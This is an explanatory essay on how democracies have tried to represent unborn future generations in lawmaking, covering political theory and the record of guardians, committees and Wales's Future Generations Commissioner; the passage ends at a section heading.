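# Legal representation of future generations in lawmaking and institutions

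## Why future people have no voice in lawmaking, and whether anyone can speak for them

The legal representation of future generations is the attempt to give people not yet born some influence over the laws that will shape their lives. The term "future generations" excludes children and young adults, who, unlike the unborn, can protest, petition and before long vote. Since the early 1990s a growing number of democracies have created public bodies to bring the interests of the unborn into government, and courts in a few countries have heard lawsuits on their behalf. Political theorists still disagree about whether any of this counts as representation.

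Spain's cuts to public research show how an ordinary budget can favour the short term. The budget official Álvaro Nadal defended the cuts by arguing that research and development were "no profitable option in the short term", a remark that González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, calls unusually blunt. Such a budget saves money in the year it passes, but the harm from scientists never trained and research never begun builds up over decades, after most of the politicians responsible have left office. Much of that harm still falls on people alive now. Decisions about nuclear waste or carbon emissions also affect people who will be born after everyone who voted on them has died.

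Favouring the present is not always wrong. González-Ricoy notes that if later generations will be richer, it may be fair to leave them some of the costs. Favouring the present is wrong when it wastes money over the long run or breaches a duty to later generations. To illustrate the waste, he cites an estimate that each dollar spent on preschool education for disadvantaged African-American children returns 12.2 dollars in long-term social gains, even after discounting those gains at 5 percent a year.

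The Legal Priorities Project, an organisation founded by lawyers to protect future generations, grew out of a student group at Harvard Law School in 2018. The group was part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, and the project's researchers wanted legal scholars to choose their questions on the same basis. In 2021 Winter, Schuett and colleagues published the project's agenda, *Legal priorities research*, which made institutional design one of four focus areas, alongside artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and research on research itself. The agenda identifies promising projects and surveys the literature in each area. One of its guiding questions is how to "cooperate most effectively with those whom we will never meet".

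Christoph Winter, who founded the Legal Priorities Project, was unsure that parliaments were the right place to start representing future people. In Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), Winter said that future people have no vote or lobby in parliaments, and that courts, which protect political minorities in liberal democracies, might serve them better. The project later narrowed its work to AI and became the Institute for Law & AI, according to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. Political theorists and political scientists have done most of the work on how institutions could represent future people.

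Their vocabulary needs a little care. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, calls a staffed public body a proxy if it has regular access to government or parliament and the function of bringing in the interests of future generations. A body that exists only on paper does not count, and neither does one confined to a single policy area. The main forms of representation are these:

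- A guardian is a proxy whose members hold office for their expertise and work independently of government, as a commissioner or ombudsperson does.
- A parliamentary committee for the future consists of sitting legislators. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, presents such committees in *Institutional Innovation for Future Generations* (2026) as a way to make parliamentary debate more future-oriented.
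- A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected members of the public, who hear experts, deliberate and advise.
- Legal standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court, and some courts have let living people bring claims for the unborn.

A proxy has hard power if decision-makers cannot ignore it. Rose counts three instruments as hard power: a right to sue, a veto that delays a bill, and a recommendation that officials must answer in writing, giving reasons if they depart from it. Everything else, such as advice, reports and publicity, is soft power.

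### Four sources of short-termism

Short-termism is the tendency of political systems to favour near-term benefits over larger long-term ones. MacKenzie (2013), in a doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, lists four explanations scholars give for it: short electoral cycles, voters' immediate concerns, powerful actors with short-term interests, and the political powerlessness of people who do not yet exist.

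Elections are the most familiar reason lawmakers neglect future people. John and MacAskill (2021), in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, put the usual horizon of elected officials at two to five years. A politician who wants another term prefers benefits that voters can see and credit before the election, and has an incentive to hide or postpone the costs. Budget rules make this worse because official estimates of a law's cost often cover only a few years.

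Voters are less impatient than their reputation suggests. In an experiment on how the timing of a policy's benefits affects public support, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) found that people discounted delayed benefits significantly, largely because they doubted that the policy would work as promised and that later governments would keep to it. They found little evidence of plain impatience. If that holds generally, better information and firmer commitments should increase support for policies with delayed benefits, even if voters become no more patient.

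The third source is money and economic influence. Politicians depend on firms and other organisations for campaign funds, or fear their influence on the economy, and when those organisations plan for the short term, they push policy in that direction too. The fourth is the absence of future people themselves. González-Ricoy and Rey (2019), in *Enfranchising the future*, trace this complaint to the Brundtland Report of 1987, which observed that future generations "do not vote" and "have no political or financial power".

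MacKenzie sets out these explanations to challenge the conclusion that democracies cannot plan ahead. The record gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. Democracies vary widely in how much debt they run up, how much they spend on education and how well they look after their forests. González-Ricoy points out that elections cannot explain these differences, because all democracies hold them. The four explanations also call for different remedies, and only the last concerns future people's lack of a voice. Even a commissioner who speaks well for future people still has to persuade a minister who faces voters, donors and an election in eighteen months.

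### The democratic case for representation

Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren argued in 1983 that future people should be represented in lawmaking. In a passage that Rose quotes, they wrote that in modern democracies "no special institutional mechanisms exist to secure representation of future people's interests", and that elected representatives naturally attend to those who can vote them in or out. Later writers have linked this complaint to the all-affected principle, the view that a decision should take into account the interests of everyone it affects. Because today's laws affect people who will live in a hundred years, the principle implies that a parliament that ignores their interests falls short as a democracy, even if its elections are fair.

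González-Ricoy and Rey distinguish two arguments for representing future generations, one based on justice between generations and the other on democratic legitimacy. In the first, representation is a means to justice, so a government may drop it if a carbon tax or a trust fund would work better. The legitimacy argument gives future people a claim to be included whether or not including them improves policy.

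The legitimacy argument depends on what "affected" means. Ludvig Beckman, a political theorist, reads it in a legal sense, so that people have a claim to inclusion only if the law binds them. Present climate policy will change the world of people born in 2150 without binding them legally, so on this reading they have no claim. Most writers prefer the causal reading, which includes future people because present policy changes the world they will live in.

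John and MacAskill expect future people to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one, so a strict headcount would leave the living with almost no say. Rose proposes a more modest test, under which a body counts as a proxy if it gives the interests of future generations at least as much weight as all the other interests it represents combined. This requirement stops a proxy from dropping future generations' interests whenever they conflict with others, but the all-affected principle does not itself determine how much weight they should get.

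Young people can only partly represent the unborn. Teenagers will live through some of the damage from climate change, but González-Ricoy and Rey observe that young people may still prefer adaptation, such as sea walls that protect them within a decade or two, to emission cuts whose main benefits come after their deaths.

### Representatives whom nobody appointed

Representation normally means that people act through someone else. Americans can say that they made the laws Congress passes, because they chose its members and can remove them. Future people cannot choose a representative or remove one who serves them badly. The political philosopher Anja Karnein warns that without such authorisation, and with so much doubt about what future people will want, speaking for them becomes a convenient way to promote one's own agenda.

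One reply drops the requirement of consent. Andrew Rehfeld, another political theorist, holds that a person represents a group when the relevant audience recognises them as the group's representative, just as foreign governments may accept whoever controls a country's army as representing that country. Rose bases the idea of a proxy on this account. The audience is the parliament or government that grants the proxy regular access. Since nobody can ask future people what their interests are, the proxy presents construed interests, meaning what the proxy takes those interests to be.

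This account accurately describes what such a body does and gives researchers a usable way to identify one. It is weaker as an answer to Karnein, because the audience consists of present politicians, whose short horizons created the problem and who can withdraw recognition whenever the proxy becomes a nuisance. González-Ricoy and Rey side with those who want limits on whom an audience may accept, such as requiring a visible match between what the representative has publicly stood for and what future people are likely to need.

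In a paper for the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, the political scientist Graham Smith argues that an office for future generations has a role in creating opportunities for citizens to take part, and that its legitimacy and survival may both depend on doing so. Citizens who question an office can expose a commissioner's pet causes, and they may defend the office when a government wants to close it. Their participation usefully makes the office answerable to living citizens, but they have present interests and are not the people the office speaks for.

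### Uncertain and conflicting interests

Nobody knows what people in 2200 will value, and the uncertainty grows for later generations. The usual response is to look for interests that hardly depend on taste. People will need food, water and a tolerable climate, and they will presumably want their basic rights respected. González-Ricoy argues on similar grounds that the living owe the unborn sufficiency, meaning conditions in which nobody falls below a minimum standard of living. Securing a minimum defined by basic needs requires far less knowledge than achieving full equality between distant generations, which would require knowledge that no government has.

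Under Dennis Thompson's idea of trusteeship, the living hold democratic government in trust and must hand it on in a state that lets later citizens decide for themselves. A trustee need not guess what those citizens will choose. Karnein objects that respect for autonomy normally means deferring to people's actual preferences, which are missing here. This objection has some force against a trustee who prescribes detailed policies, but much less against one who opposes an irreversible loss, since keeping options open is useful to people with almost any preferences.

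Future people will also disagree among themselves. Each generation has reason to want another to bear the costs of climate policy, and each will include rich and poor. "The interests of future generations" therefore include many that conflict. A minimum standard settles the cases in which one party would fall below it. In other cases, a representative has to choose between future people without an election to decide the matter.

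### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised another difficulty. Suppose a parliament must decide whether to close the country's coal mines. The decision affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century the two options lead to different populations. If parliament keeps the mines open, a woman born there in 2130 might live with floods and poor harvests but still have a life worth living. Had parliament closed the mines, she would never have existed, so the decision did not make her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The same is true of everyone she knows, which makes it hard to say whom the decision harmed.

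Many philosophers reject the conclusion, and one way to do so is to appeal to a minimum standard. If the living owe every later generation tolerable conditions, the woman has a complaint whenever hers fall short, and she need not compare her life with another she might have led. But this gives no complaint to a generation that is comfortable but much poorer than the one that could have existed instead. Another response is to represent the unborn as a group. An office that argues for flood defences in 2130 speaks for whoever will live behind them, and it need not know who those people will be.

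A related objection holds that people who do not exist have no rights, so nobody can owe them anything. González-Ricoy and Rey report two answers: that future people will have rights, which already constrain what the living may do, and that some duties don't correspond to anyone's rights. Tremmel (2021), in *Four Branches Model of Government*, defends offices for future generations against both objections and against the charge that we don't know what future people will want. To keep such offices democratically legitimate, however, Tremmel would let them propose legislation but not delay or block it, which rules out one of the hard powers on Rose's list.

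Karsten Klint Jensen concludes instead that lawmakers should consider future people but that nobody should claim to represent them. The duty to weigh their interests then falls on every legislator and voter. This avoids the puzzles about consent and fits the argument from justice, which doesn't require a representative, but it fits the argument from legitimacy less well. It also leaves the duty with officials who have strong reasons to neglect it, so some institution may still have to hold them to it. The two positions differ less in practice than in theory, because an office that compels ministers to explain how they weighed the long term could satisfy either one.

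### Reforms, and an assembly paid by its successors

John and MacAskill pass over most of this dispute and ask which institutions would lengthen governments' horizons. They propose four:

- research institutes within government, with archivists, free to set their own agenda and report on long-term trends;
- posterity impact assessments, which would make legislators publish the expected long-run effects of a bill;
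- futures assemblies, meaning permanent citizens' assemblies with a mandate to advise on behalf of future generations;
- a legislative house for future generations, whose consent every law would need.

They think governments could adopt the first three at once, but describe the fourth as speculative. Many governments already require environmental impact statements, which are a precedent for the assessments. The evidence for research institutes comes largely from the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 study, 91 percent of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful, but this is only indirect evidence that laws served later generations any better.

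Tyler John has since described the futures assembly in detail in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*. No government has tried the design, but it is a serious attempt to hold lawmakers accountable to future people, who cannot do so themselves. Between 100 and 600 randomly chosen citizens would serve a single term of three to five years on a legislator's salary. They would not run for election or raise campaign funds, which removes two of the pressures to favour the short term.

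A mandate to serve the future might be enough to motivate an assembly's members to do so. John cites a survey in which a sizable minority of parents, when asked to vote on behalf of their children, chose a different party from their usual one. But parents voting for their own living children are in a very different position from citizens deciding for strangers in 2150. John also proposes that the assembly sitting about thirty years later audit its predecessor and set the earlier members' pension bonuses according to how well they had served the future.

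By itself, this extends the horizon to thirty years. The chain of audits is meant to extend it further. A later assembly will audit the auditors, judging both their policies and how fairly they assessed the first assembly. To earn a bonus, the auditors must reward what that later assembly will approve of. The first assembly can work this out, so it has to think sixty years ahead, and the same reasoning extends the horizon with each further audit.

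The economist Charlotte Siegmann gives the conditions in an appendix. Let δ be the share of a future bonus's value that members discount today, because they are impatient, may die first, or fear that a government will abolish the scheme. Let γ be the satisfaction an auditor gets from paying out a dollar, as a share of the satisfaction of receiving one. The chain can hold only if

γ < 1 − δ

The reason is easier to see with invented figures. If δ is 0.6, a dollar due in thirty years is worth 40 cents now. If acting for the future also costs a member the equivalent of $20,000, the bonus must be at least $50,000. An auditor with γ at 0.1 would get $5,000 worth of pleasure from paying that bonus to a member who had not earned it. A reward of $12,500 for judging strictly, also due in thirty years, is just enough to prevent this. The next auditor, who decides whether the first has earned the $12,500,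 needs a reward of only $3,125. With γ at 0.5, the two rewards are $62,500 and $78,125, and they keep rising with each further auditor until nobody could believe the promise to pay them.

People do generally value their own money several times more than a stranger's, so the inequality is not far-fetched. But satisfying it is not enough to make the assembly work, because the same mathematics allows a corrupt version in which every assembly pays its predecessor whatever it did, expecting the same favour in return. John expects members to settle on the honest version, because their mandate points to it and because the public would abolish an assembly that merely enriched itself. A fixed end date is a separate risk, because the last assembly has no auditor. If the others doubt that it will judge fairly, that doubt weakens the incentive for each earlier assembly in turn. Auditors also need good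 records to tell foresight from luck, so John adds independent archivists. Even if everything works, John expects the incentive to reach a hundred to a thousand years ahead, not a million.

Abolition is the hardest of these risks to prevent by design. Members will heavily discount a pension bonus if they doubt that the assembly will outlast the next few governments. John thinks future-oriented bodies have tended to lose their place in government because they had too much formal power, and therefore recommends mostly soft powers. But Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment even though it had no formal powers. John also suggests that ad hoc auditors should still pay the bonuses after a repeal. This weakens the threat of abolition that was supposed to keep the assembly honest, although the auditors could refuse to pay.

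## What happened to the bodies that countries created

Tyler John suspects that governments abolish future-oriented bodies because they have formal power. Governments have opened and closed enough of these bodies to test this roughly, and the political scientist Michael Rose has done most of the counting. For the 2024 survey in which he defined proxies, Rose searched the 84 countries and territories rated "free" in 2022 by Freedom House, which grades political liberty. He relied mainly on laws and the bodies' own publications, and could include only bodies documented in English, French or German.

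Rose found 25 proxies in 17 countries, of which 16 still existed in 2022. The first four date from 1993, the year after the UN's sustainability summit in Rio de Janeiro, and most are European. As far as Rose knows, the United States, Australia, Italy, Spain and Poland have never had one at national level. The count is fairly generous because it includes sustainability bodies whose main documents pass his equal-weight test. Only six of the 25 have "future generations" in their names, while 17 have "sustainable". A stricter test, such as requiring evidence that a body had argued for future generations, might produce a much shorter list.

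Rose sorts the bodies by who sits on them. Nine were guardians, run by independent experts. Only four remain, although Hungary and Wales each replaced the guardian they closed. Six were made up of serving politicians or officials, and four survive. The other ten were councils of employers, unions, environmental groups and other interested parties. These have lasted best, with only Ireland and Malta closing theirs.

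Few proxies take part when governments write and pass laws. Rose divides policymaking into five stages: agenda-setting, drafting, adoption, implementation and evaluation. All 25 proxies could help set the agenda and 18 had a part in implementation, but only 11 had access to drafting and only one, in Israel, had access to adoption. Of the 16 that still exist, six have access to drafting and none to adoption. Most of the 16 can raise a problem early and comment on how officials carry out a law, but have no part in deciding its text.

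### A score for formal powers

In a follow-up study, Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, compared eight guardians, four of which no longer exist. He left out a Welsh commissioner whom the government had only ever intended as a stopgap. The comparison uses an index of formal powers with a maximum of 21 points:

- one point for each of nine instruments, which range from publicity and advice to auditing, proposing bills, delaying them and going to court;
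- one more point if any of those instruments is a hard power;
- one point for each of the five policy stages the body can reach;
- one point for each branch of government it can reach (legislature, executive and courts);
- up to three points for its legal basis: one for a decree or by-law, two for an act of parliament, three for the constitution.

| Guardian | Years | Score | Hard power | Legal basis |
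|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, Ombudsman | 2008–2011 | 19 | right to sue | constitution |
| Israel, Commissioner | 2001–2006 | 15 | delaying veto | act |
| Hungary, Deputy Commissioner | since 2012 | 13 | none | constitution |
| Wales, Commissioner | since 2016 | 12 | written reasons | act |
| Canada, Commissioner | since 1995 | 11 | none | act |
| Malta, Guardian | since 2012 | 9 | none | act |
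| UK, Sustainable Development Commission | 2000–2011 | 9 | none | agreement between governments |
| France, Council | 1993–1995 | 6 | none | decree |

The total is a rough measure, as Rose says. Publicity and the power to audit public agencies each earn one point. Hungary's deputy commissioner has no hard power but outscores the Welsh commissioner, because the constitution mentions the office and its holder can influence four of the five policy stages. Rose still classes the deputy as weak. He calls a guardian strong only if it has a hard power and a legal basis of at least an act of parliament. Only Hungary's first ombudsman, the Israeli commissioner and the Welsh commissioner meet both conditions.

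The gaps between scores also depend on how the index is weighted. In the survey's data sheet, Rose recalculates it with equal weight for instruments, stages, branches and legal basis. The Israeli commissioner then scores 68 percent of the maximum and Hungary's deputy 66 percent, though only the Hungarian office still exists. The index leaves out staff and funding because comparable figures are not available.

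### The Israeli commissioner

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its Commissioner for Future Generations in March 2001, after one member argued for it. A public committee nominated at least two candidates with a relevant degree, five years' experience and no recent political activity, and the Speaker appointed one of them. The only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a judge, who had a staff of four.

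Shoham received most draft bills and could demand information from public agencies. Whenever he judged that a bill would affect future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him to speak. The law did not give him the power to delay bills, but it set no limit on how long he could take to prepare, so in practice he could hold up a bill by not being ready.

Shoham began with the pension system and went on to drinking water, air quality, preventive healthcare and the coastline. He said he was trying to keep the widest range of choices open to future people, and did not claim to know what they would want. This is close to Thompson's idea of trusteeship. Rose's data sheet lists 166 bills that the commissioner initiated, 93 of which became law. That is a large number for such a small office, but it doesn't measure how much Shoham shaped each law or what the laws did for later generations.

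When the commissioner's term ended, the Knesset appointed no successor, although public support for the office had grown since its creation. Naama Teschner of the Knesset's research centre, quoted by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, explained that members objected to the cost and felt that the commission had "too much authority to interfere in their work". One member complained that an outsider was deciding for parliament what was morally good and bad.

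Published dates for the closure differ. Rose gives 2005 in the survey and 2006 in the follow-up. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a report for International IDEA (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), also gives both dates, in different chapters. The later date is probably right, since a chapter devoted to the commission, *Institutions for a Sustainable Future* (2021), describes it as working through 2006. The post remained in law for years afterwards. A bill to abolish it was on the agenda of the Knesset's House Committee in November 2010, according to the Knesset's minutes (2010).

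### The Hungarian ombudsman

Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations, created in 2008, worked mainly through the law. The office had 34 employees, most of them lawyers. It took petitions from citizens, investigated threats to the constitutional right to a healthy environment from public agencies and private firms, and could inspect even confidential business information. The ombudsman could suspend an official decision that directly endangered that right. He could also challenge regulations and laws, if necessary before the Constitutional Court. No other body in Rose's survey had a comparable right to sue. The ombudsman scored 19 of the 21 points, missing those for a role in adopting laws and a power to delay bills.

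In 2011 a right-wing supermajority downgraded Hungary's ombudsman for future generations. Since 2012 the role has belonged to a deputy of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, who must go through the commissioner to reach the government. In Rose's coding, the deputy lost the right to sue, the power to audit and the role of investigating citizens' petitions. Hungary's constitution still provides for a representative of future generations, but this protected only the post, not its powers. Averchenkova and colleagues describe the demotion in their text, but their table lists a single Hungarian ombudsman from "2007–present", which obscures the change.

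### Could a strong guardian ever come into being?

Two philosophers had argued that offices like these would probably never exist. Michael Kates compared creating one to pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps, because politicians too short-sighted to protect future people have no motive to set up an office that would force them to. Karsten Klint Jensen made much the same argument. Kates allowed that such an office might become possible if other reforms changed politicians' incentives first.

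To test this, Rose checked whether Hungary, Israel and Wales met five conditions when each created its strong guardian. The conditions, which should make politicians less short-sighted, were power concentrated in few governing parties, institutions that are easy to change, good economic growth, low unemployment, and a public that cares about more than material security. Wales met four, and its result on the number of parties was unclear. Hungary met only the condition on parties, and Israel met none. Hungary and Israel nevertheless created the two most powerful guardians, although the theory made them least likely there.

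This refutes the claim that strong guardians are impossible. It is weaker evidence against the claim that politicians seldom want one, since Rose found only three in three decades and does not know how many attempts failed. His conditions are also only indirect evidence of what politicians wanted. For example, slow growth in Hungary in 2008 does not show how much the legislators who voted for the ombudsman cared about the distant future.

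Knesset members may not have foreseen the Israeli commissioner's veto, which arose because the law set no deadline. But the commission's own account, available as the World Future Council's *Knesset Paper* (2016), describes the idea behind the law as including "the means to prevent such legislation from taking place". That suggests the founders wanted more than an adviser.

### Do strong guardians survive?

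A second prediction is that even if a parliament creates a strong guardian, elected politicians will turn on it once it uses its powers. Rose attributes this view to several writers, including Jones, O'Brien and Ryan in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*. Two of the three strong guardians no longer exist, compared with two of the five weak ones. With so few cases, one more closure among the weak guardians would almost erase the difference.

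How the strong guardians ended is better evidence than the count. As predicted, Knesset members objected to the commissioner's authority over their own work. The Hungarian evidence is weaker, since Rose says only that the office "reportedly" ended because of conflicts over its independent strength.

The type of hard power may matter more than the total score. Rose's data sheet lists two working proxies with hard power, the Welsh commissioner and Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development, although Averchenkova and colleagues cite Rose's survey for the claim that the Welsh commissioner is the only one. The Belgian council dates from 1997 and brings together employers, unions, environmental groups and others. In 2022 it issued 15 recommendations, on subjects such as pesticides and how easily products can be repaired. The law requires the Belgian government to give its reasons when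 it decides not to follow a recommendation.

Of the four bodies with hard power, the two that could delay a bill or go to court have closed, and the two that can only demand reasons remain. A duty to give reasons leaves the decision with elected politicians, which avoids the Knesset members' main complaint. But this comparison covers only four bodies, and the Belgian council is not a guardian.

### Why weak guardians closed too

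Having too much power cannot explain what happened to the bodies in France and Britain. France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations could do little except publicise its views and give advice. Its president resigned in protest when the government decided to carry out nuclear weapons tests. The government never refilled the council's seats after the first term, though the founding decree stayed in force until 2003.

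Britain's Sustainable Development Commission had 60 staff, but it depended on the government for money and existed under an agreement that the UK's governments could change at any time. It closed in 2011, and budget cuts were among the stated reasons. Rose suggests that a very weak guardian may come to seem unnecessary, or that its members may become so frustrated that they protest.

Malta's guardian has the same score as the British commission but has survived. Its members stepped down because its initial budget was so small, and the government responded with more money and staff. One difference is that Malta's guardian is based on an act of parliament, as were all of the eight bodies except the French and British ones. The Israeli commissioner also had an act and did not survive, but an act does prevent a government from formally abolishing an office on its own.

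Rose concludes that guardians last longest when they have medium powers, a firm legal basis and some mutual dependence with politicians. The advice is sensible, but he arrived at "medium" after seeing which bodies had survived, and the evidence that bodies with few powers close sooner is weak. He reports in the survey that the four lowest-scoring bodies have all closed, but his data sheet shows only three below 7 points, including the Welsh stopgap. The fourth, a Swiss committee, scored 7, as did four bodies that still exist.

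A long-lasting body may also have had little influence. Rose coded what laws and documents allow each body to do, but did not measure whether any policy changed as a result. A guardian might have many powers but seldom use them, or might persuade a receptive government despite having only modest powers.

### Committees made up of politicians

Finland's Committee for the Future, one of the surviving bodies with 7 points, is made up of sitting legislators. Parliament set it up as a temporary committee in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. It takes no part in routine lawmaking. Once every parliamentary term, the government submits a Report on the Future, on subjects such as growth, population and geopolitics, and the committee responds. The committee also assesses new technologies, sends opinions to other committees and chooses its own topics, with a horizon of 20 to 50 years.

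Legislators have some advantages over a commissioner in this work. They were elected, so colleagues cannot dismiss them as outsiders, and they can take what they learn into their parties and into votes on laws. But they also answer to present voters and have responsibilities besides the long term. A committee member who publicly opposes a popular project may lose their seat, a risk that a commissioner avoids by not having to seek re-election.

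Committees differ in how directly they are involved in legislation. Germany's Parliamentary Advisory Council on Sustainable Development checks the assessments of long-term effects that the government attaches to draft laws, and Rose gives it 10 points. The political scientists Lucy Kinski and Kerry Whiteside found that its members see themselves as representatives of future generations. In Chile, a Senate committee created in 2011 helped bring about a science ministry in 2018.

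Averchenkova and colleagues count 12 parliamentary committees for the future worldwide, nine of them still active. This record looks better than the guardians', but most of the 12 date from 2015 or later and have had less time to be closed. The dates also need checking, because their table dates the German council to 2025, while their text and Rose both date it to 2004. Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay have each closed a committee. In Argentina and Brazil, the closures followed a change in the parliamentary majority or in the position of the committee's main sponsor, so having politicians as members does not protect a committee from being closed after an election.

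Averchenkova and colleagues judge that committees do best when they stay away from day-to-day legislation, and that they attract criticism when they intervene in decisions. None has obtained binding powers or equal standing with other committees. Finland's may therefore have lasted partly because nobody sees it as a threat. Averchenkova and colleagues credit it with stimulating debate about the long-term effects of policy. They also credit Finland's wider system of foresight, the structured study of possible futures, with helping to meet policy commitments such as the country's low-carbon plans for 2035. The committee is only one part of that system, so its own effect on policy is hard to isolate.

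### Independence, money and cross-party support

For their chapter on independent institutions, Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed seven people in March and April 2026, on condition of anonymity. All seven work on institutions for future generations as practitioners, researchers or advocates, so they know the field first-hand but also have reasons to want such bodies to succeed.

Interviewees called independence from political power essential, and one said that institutions fail "when they're not independent". Rose's cases support this only in part. The French and British bodies depended heavily on government and closed, but the Hungarian ombudsman and the Israeli commissioner, the most independent of the eight, closed too. Canada's commissioner falls in between, because the law protects the commissioner's duties but a superior, the Auditor General, controls staff and budget. It seems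 that an office can be free to criticise and still last a long time, especially when someone with standing in government has an interest in keeping it.

Several interviewees said that many institutions lack the money, staff and technical skill for even their core work. More money can also provoke opposition, as the complaints about cost in Israel showed. Averchenkova and colleagues recommend guaranteed funding, perhaps starting small and growing over time. They also suggest considering bodies with several members, so that an institution does not depend on one person's popularity. Rose's eight cases do not support this suggestion, since two of the three guardians with several members closed, compared with two of the five with a single head.

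Interviewees most consistently mentioned support from several parties as a protection. One thought the cause could appeal to the centre-left as social justice, to centrists as effective government and to the right as long-term competitiveness. But the Israeli and Hungarian offices both began with broad cross-party support. All four guardians that closed did so around a change of government, so support at the founding matters less than whether the next government still wants the office.

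## Wales after ten years of a Future Generations Commissioner

The Welsh commissioner faced that test in May 2026, when an election brought in a new government. Until then the office had dealt only with governments led by Labour, the party that created it. The office is the only one of Rose's three strong guardians that still operates.

### How the Act works

The Welsh parliament, now called the Senedd, passed the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act in 2015. The Act sets seven goals for Wales to reach by 2050: to be prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, and a vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language. Each public body under the Act must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to these goals, and take steps to meet them. The duty applies to 56 bodies, according to *Fit for the Future* (2026), a study of the Act's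 first ten years by the Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee. The list in Senedd Research's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* includes Welsh ministers, councils, health boards, national parks and the National Library.

Public bodies must also follow the "sustainable development principle", which comes from the Brundtland Report: they should meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The Act divides this principle into five ways of working:

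- long-term: balance short-term needs against the need to protect long-term ones;
- prevention: act to stop problems from occurring or getting worse;
- integration: consider how an objective affects all seven goals and the work of other public bodies;
- collaboration: work with others who could help to meet the objective;
- involvement: include people with an interest in the goals, who should reflect the diversity of the area.

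A health board with an extra £1 million, for example, must consider whether an exercise programme would do more good over twenty years than another ward. It should also consult patients and the local council. The Act does not require the board to choose either one.

The Act covers people alive today as well as the unborn, and its horizon is fairly short. Derek Walker, Future Generations Commissioner for Wales since 2023, opens his *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) with a letter from Ameerah, an invented ten-year-old living in 2050. A child of that age would be born around 2040, when most of today's voters will still be alive. The letter is a small example of construed interests. Ameerah gives thanks for clean air and because "people have enough to live good lives". Almost any child would want these things, but the letter leaves open how much people alive today should give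 up for her.

Two officials check how public bodies apply the Act. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, examines whether they follow the sustainable development principle when they set objectives and take steps to meet them. He told the committee that this restricts him largely to how bodies set objectives, and that he would like to examine more of what they do. The commissioner advises public bodies, monitors their progress and publishes a national report a year before each Senedd election. Walker called his role the weakest type of commissioner in Wales. The Welsh Language Commissioner can enforce legal standards and the Children's Commissioner defends a defined set of rights, while Walker's job is to promote and encourage.

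The First Minister appoints the commissioner, and the government pays for the office. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the office receives £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. That is about 5 pence for every £1,000 the public sector spends.

### A section 20 review

The commissioner's strongest power is a formal review under section 20 of the Act. It works as follows:

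1. The commissioner chooses a subject and the public bodies to examine. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) describes how Walker announced Project Ynni, a review of energy policy, on 15 July 2026 ("ynni" is Welsh for energy). He invited comments over the summer and planned to settle the formal focus in October.
2. The commissioner gathers evidence, which public bodies must supply. The text of section 20, *Reviews by the Commissioner*, allows him to examine the steps a body has taken, how far it is meeting its objectives, and whether it set them in line with the sustainable development principle. He must take account of any examination by the Auditor General.
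3. The commissioner publishes a report and may recommend a course of action.
4. The public body publishes its response. The official notes on the Act, *Sections 20 to 22*, refer to a "duty to follow recommendations", but a body may depart from one if it has good reason or chooses an alternative, provided it explains why.

Project Ynni is too recent to illustrate the later steps. Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe, completed a review of the Welsh Government that she had opened on 31 January 2022. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review* reports that her team held more than 40 evidence sessions. The government responded with a "Continuous Learning and Improvement Plan" for applying the Act in its own work.

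A body that refuses a recommendation and publishes proper reasons has met its legal duty. The commissioner cannot fine or overrule it and has no special power to take it to court. Walker told the Senedd committee that a review was "not a strong power", although it was the strongest he had. Howe said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a body act. Such threats leave little public record, so the number of reviews probably understates the power's effect.

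Before 2026 the office had completed only two reviews, both under Howe. Reviews are expensive, and the office used to save up for them. Walker said that a change in accounting rules now stops him from holding reserves, which leaves him more dependent on ministers for the money to investigate them.

Accounts differ on what the reviews achieved. In a Senedd written answer in March 2026 (*WQ98173*), Jane Hutt, the minister responsible for the Act, credited the commissioner's work with helping to bring about a legal duty on socially responsible procurement. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee it was unclear whether the reviews had led to any change. Both could be right, since a new plan or duty shows that a review influenced the government's procedures, but not that its spending or services improved.

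### The motorway that Wales did not build

Supporters most often link the Act to a decision about the M4 motorway. The Welsh Government had long planned a relief road south of Newport, costing about £1.4 billion, that would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a wetland with protected wildlife. Howe opposed the road at a public inquiry. She argued that ministers had misapplied the Act by letting economic gains outweigh environmental harm, and that improved public transport would serve later generations better than another road.

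The inspector heard the objections to the M4 relief road and still recommended building it. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road. He cited its cost, given the state of the Welsh budget, and gave more weight than the inspector had to environmental damage, a point that Sophie Howe, the Future Generations Commissioner, had pressed for two years.

Howe's arguments may have made it easier to refuse the road, but they cannot fully explain the decision. Environmental groups had fought the plan for much longer, and it had divided Labour members of the Senedd. Drakeford's predecessor, Carwyn Jones, had supported the road while the same Act was in force and Howe was objecting to the plan. The change of First Minister and the pressure on the budget therefore explain at least part of the result. Howe herself was among the witnesses who told the committee that it is hard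 to prove the Act caused a particular decision.

### Other evidence of effect

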